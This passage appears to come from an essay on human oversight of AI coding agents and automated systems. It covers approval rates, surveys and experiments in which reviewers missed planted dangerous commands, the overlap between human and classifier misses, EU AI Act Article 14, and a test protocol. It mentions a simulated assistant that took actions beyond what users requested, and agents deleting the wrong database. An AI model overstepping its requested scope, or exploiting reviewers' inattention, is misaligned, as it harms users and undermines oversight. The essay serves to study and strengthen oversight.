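The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists a later amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. In 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. The car is still driving itself during those 10 seconds, so the higher speed mainly places greater demands on its sensors and brakes. If the driver had been the only safeguard, the change would have placed greater demands on the driver, as the extension of MCAS did on pilots.

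The UN rules for driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, cover systems that help with driving without taking it over completely. The driver remains responsible, has to keep watching, and may need to notice a fault without a prompt from the car.

### What approval rates reveal about agents

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission before doing something risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't measure how many errors users miss, so it isn't enough to conclude that they are careless.

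Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random approves 97% and, on average, catches 3% of the dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer rejects only the two dangerous requests and so has a higher approval rate, 99.8%.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

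In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

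Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which mattered because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Both surveys relied on volunteers' own accounts, so their percentages may not apply to developers in general.

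Some users supervise agents mainly by interrupting them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. An Anthropic study from February 2026, as reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom but did not intervene much more often. Interruption counts, like approval rates, don't show which errors went unnoticed.

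### Experiments that count missed errors

Researchers can measure how often people catch wrong actions only if they know which actions are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through an outside firm for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

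Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused 137 of those 937 commands (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed (5.2%). The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it comes from a company explaining why it had just replaced manual approval with the classifier as the default for many customers. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, and developers might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. The experiment shows that people can miss an obvious danger most of the time, but the 13.6% figure may not hold elsewhere.

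In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to approve every action, they allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the request.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32%. Yan also let people write rules in advance, but they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in every version of the experiment reported a high degree of control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how many actions they stopped.

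Whether a person reacts in time also depends on the type of fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained confident. Many had tested the program, but not in a way that could reveal the defect. A developer who measures only how well people catch faults that fail a check will therefore overestimate how well they catch faults that pass.

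### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system classed as high-risk must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

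Article 14 takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, along with the Act's other postponed duties for high-risk systems. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can run commands, so many of the agents in these studies would fall outside the article.

The article doesn't set a maximum response time or a minimum detection rate. A provider might add a stop button and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether anyone presses the button in time. The surveys and experiments on agents suggest that knowing about a risk does little to protect against it. The word "effectively" gives regulators a good reason to ask for test results.

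### Keeping people, and limiting the harm when they fail

The best reason to keep people involved is that they can handle situations nobody planned for. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed. An automatic safeguard can fail to detect a fault that its designers never considered.

People also improve agents' ordinary work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that worked with people outperformed fully autonomous ones. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes one of these agents, CowPilot, which did better when it asked for help after getting stuck. A person helping a stuck agent has a specific question to answer and time to think about it, unlike someone trying to spot one bad command among hundreds of good ones.

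Anthropic's usage data fit this distinction. Users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they catch 39% of errors. Asking people less often, about decisions they can understand, may make better use of their attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent stops limit how far an error can spread, but each one uses some of the reviewer's attention.

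The reason to limit an AI system is that a limit works even when the person overseeing it is slow, tired or wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 100 destructive commands in a million actions. If users catch 13.6% of them, 86 go ahead. A classifier that catches 89% lets through 11. But if the company still relies on users and adds backups that can undo 95% of the damage, only about 4 commands cause permanent loss, so the backups would do more good than replacing the users with the classifier.

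Restoring a backup can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. The developer has to prevent these harms, for example by keeping passwords out of the agent's reach or holding outgoing messages for an hour. Developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, in more than half of the answers they wanted agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible.

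Limits also depend on assumptions, as the unexpected internet connection in Anthropic's security exercises showed. But engineers can test a network connection before each run, while they can't test in advance whether a particular user will be paying attention at a given moment. It seems best to judge a fault by what happens if nobody responds in time, and to rely on people only at a measured success rate. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the poor results of its experiment, because reviewing one important change is easier than staying alert through many routine requests.

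### How to test whether people will respond

Boeing's simulator tests had three weaknesses: the pilots expected a fault, the other alarms were left out, and the stabilizer moved without a simulated sensor failure. If a company wants to claim that users will stop its coding agent from deleting the wrong database, it could run a better test by correcting all three.

1. Plant the cause of the fault. The company could leave an outdated file that gives the live database the name of a test copy, and let the agent reach the wrong command by itself. The agent's explanations and logs would then look as they would in a real incident. Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so its testers had neither the misleading explanations nor the clues that a real fault might produce.
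2. Use ordinary customers and don't tell them what the test is about. Each person should face only one fault, because people respond differently once they have seen one. Drivers were a second faster on their second take-over.
3. Reproduce a normal working day. The fault should arrive after dozens of harmless requests, while the user has messages to answer and perhaps a second agent to supervise.
4. Measure the whole recovery. The user has to notice the problem, stop the deletion in time and restore anything already lost. Someone who never responds counts as a failure and must not disappear from the average response time.
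5. Include sessions without a fault. A user who refuses everything would catch every error but make the agent useless. Yan checked for this and found that people who approved each action individually still let 94% of the necessary ones go ahead.

The company should choose the success rate it needs before it sees the results. If 59 users all succeed, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar users would. To show 99% with the same confidence, 299 users must all succeed. If the company needs 99.99%, no practical test will show it, and the company has to make the agent safer instead.

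The test should run on an isolated copy of the database, and the company should explain the deception to participants afterwards. The company also has to repeat the test when it changes the model, the agent's tools or the wording of the requests, since each of these can change what users notice. If too many users fail, a clearer warning may help. The company could also have the agent rename a database and keep it for 30 days before deleting it, which would give a user who approved the wrong command time to notice.
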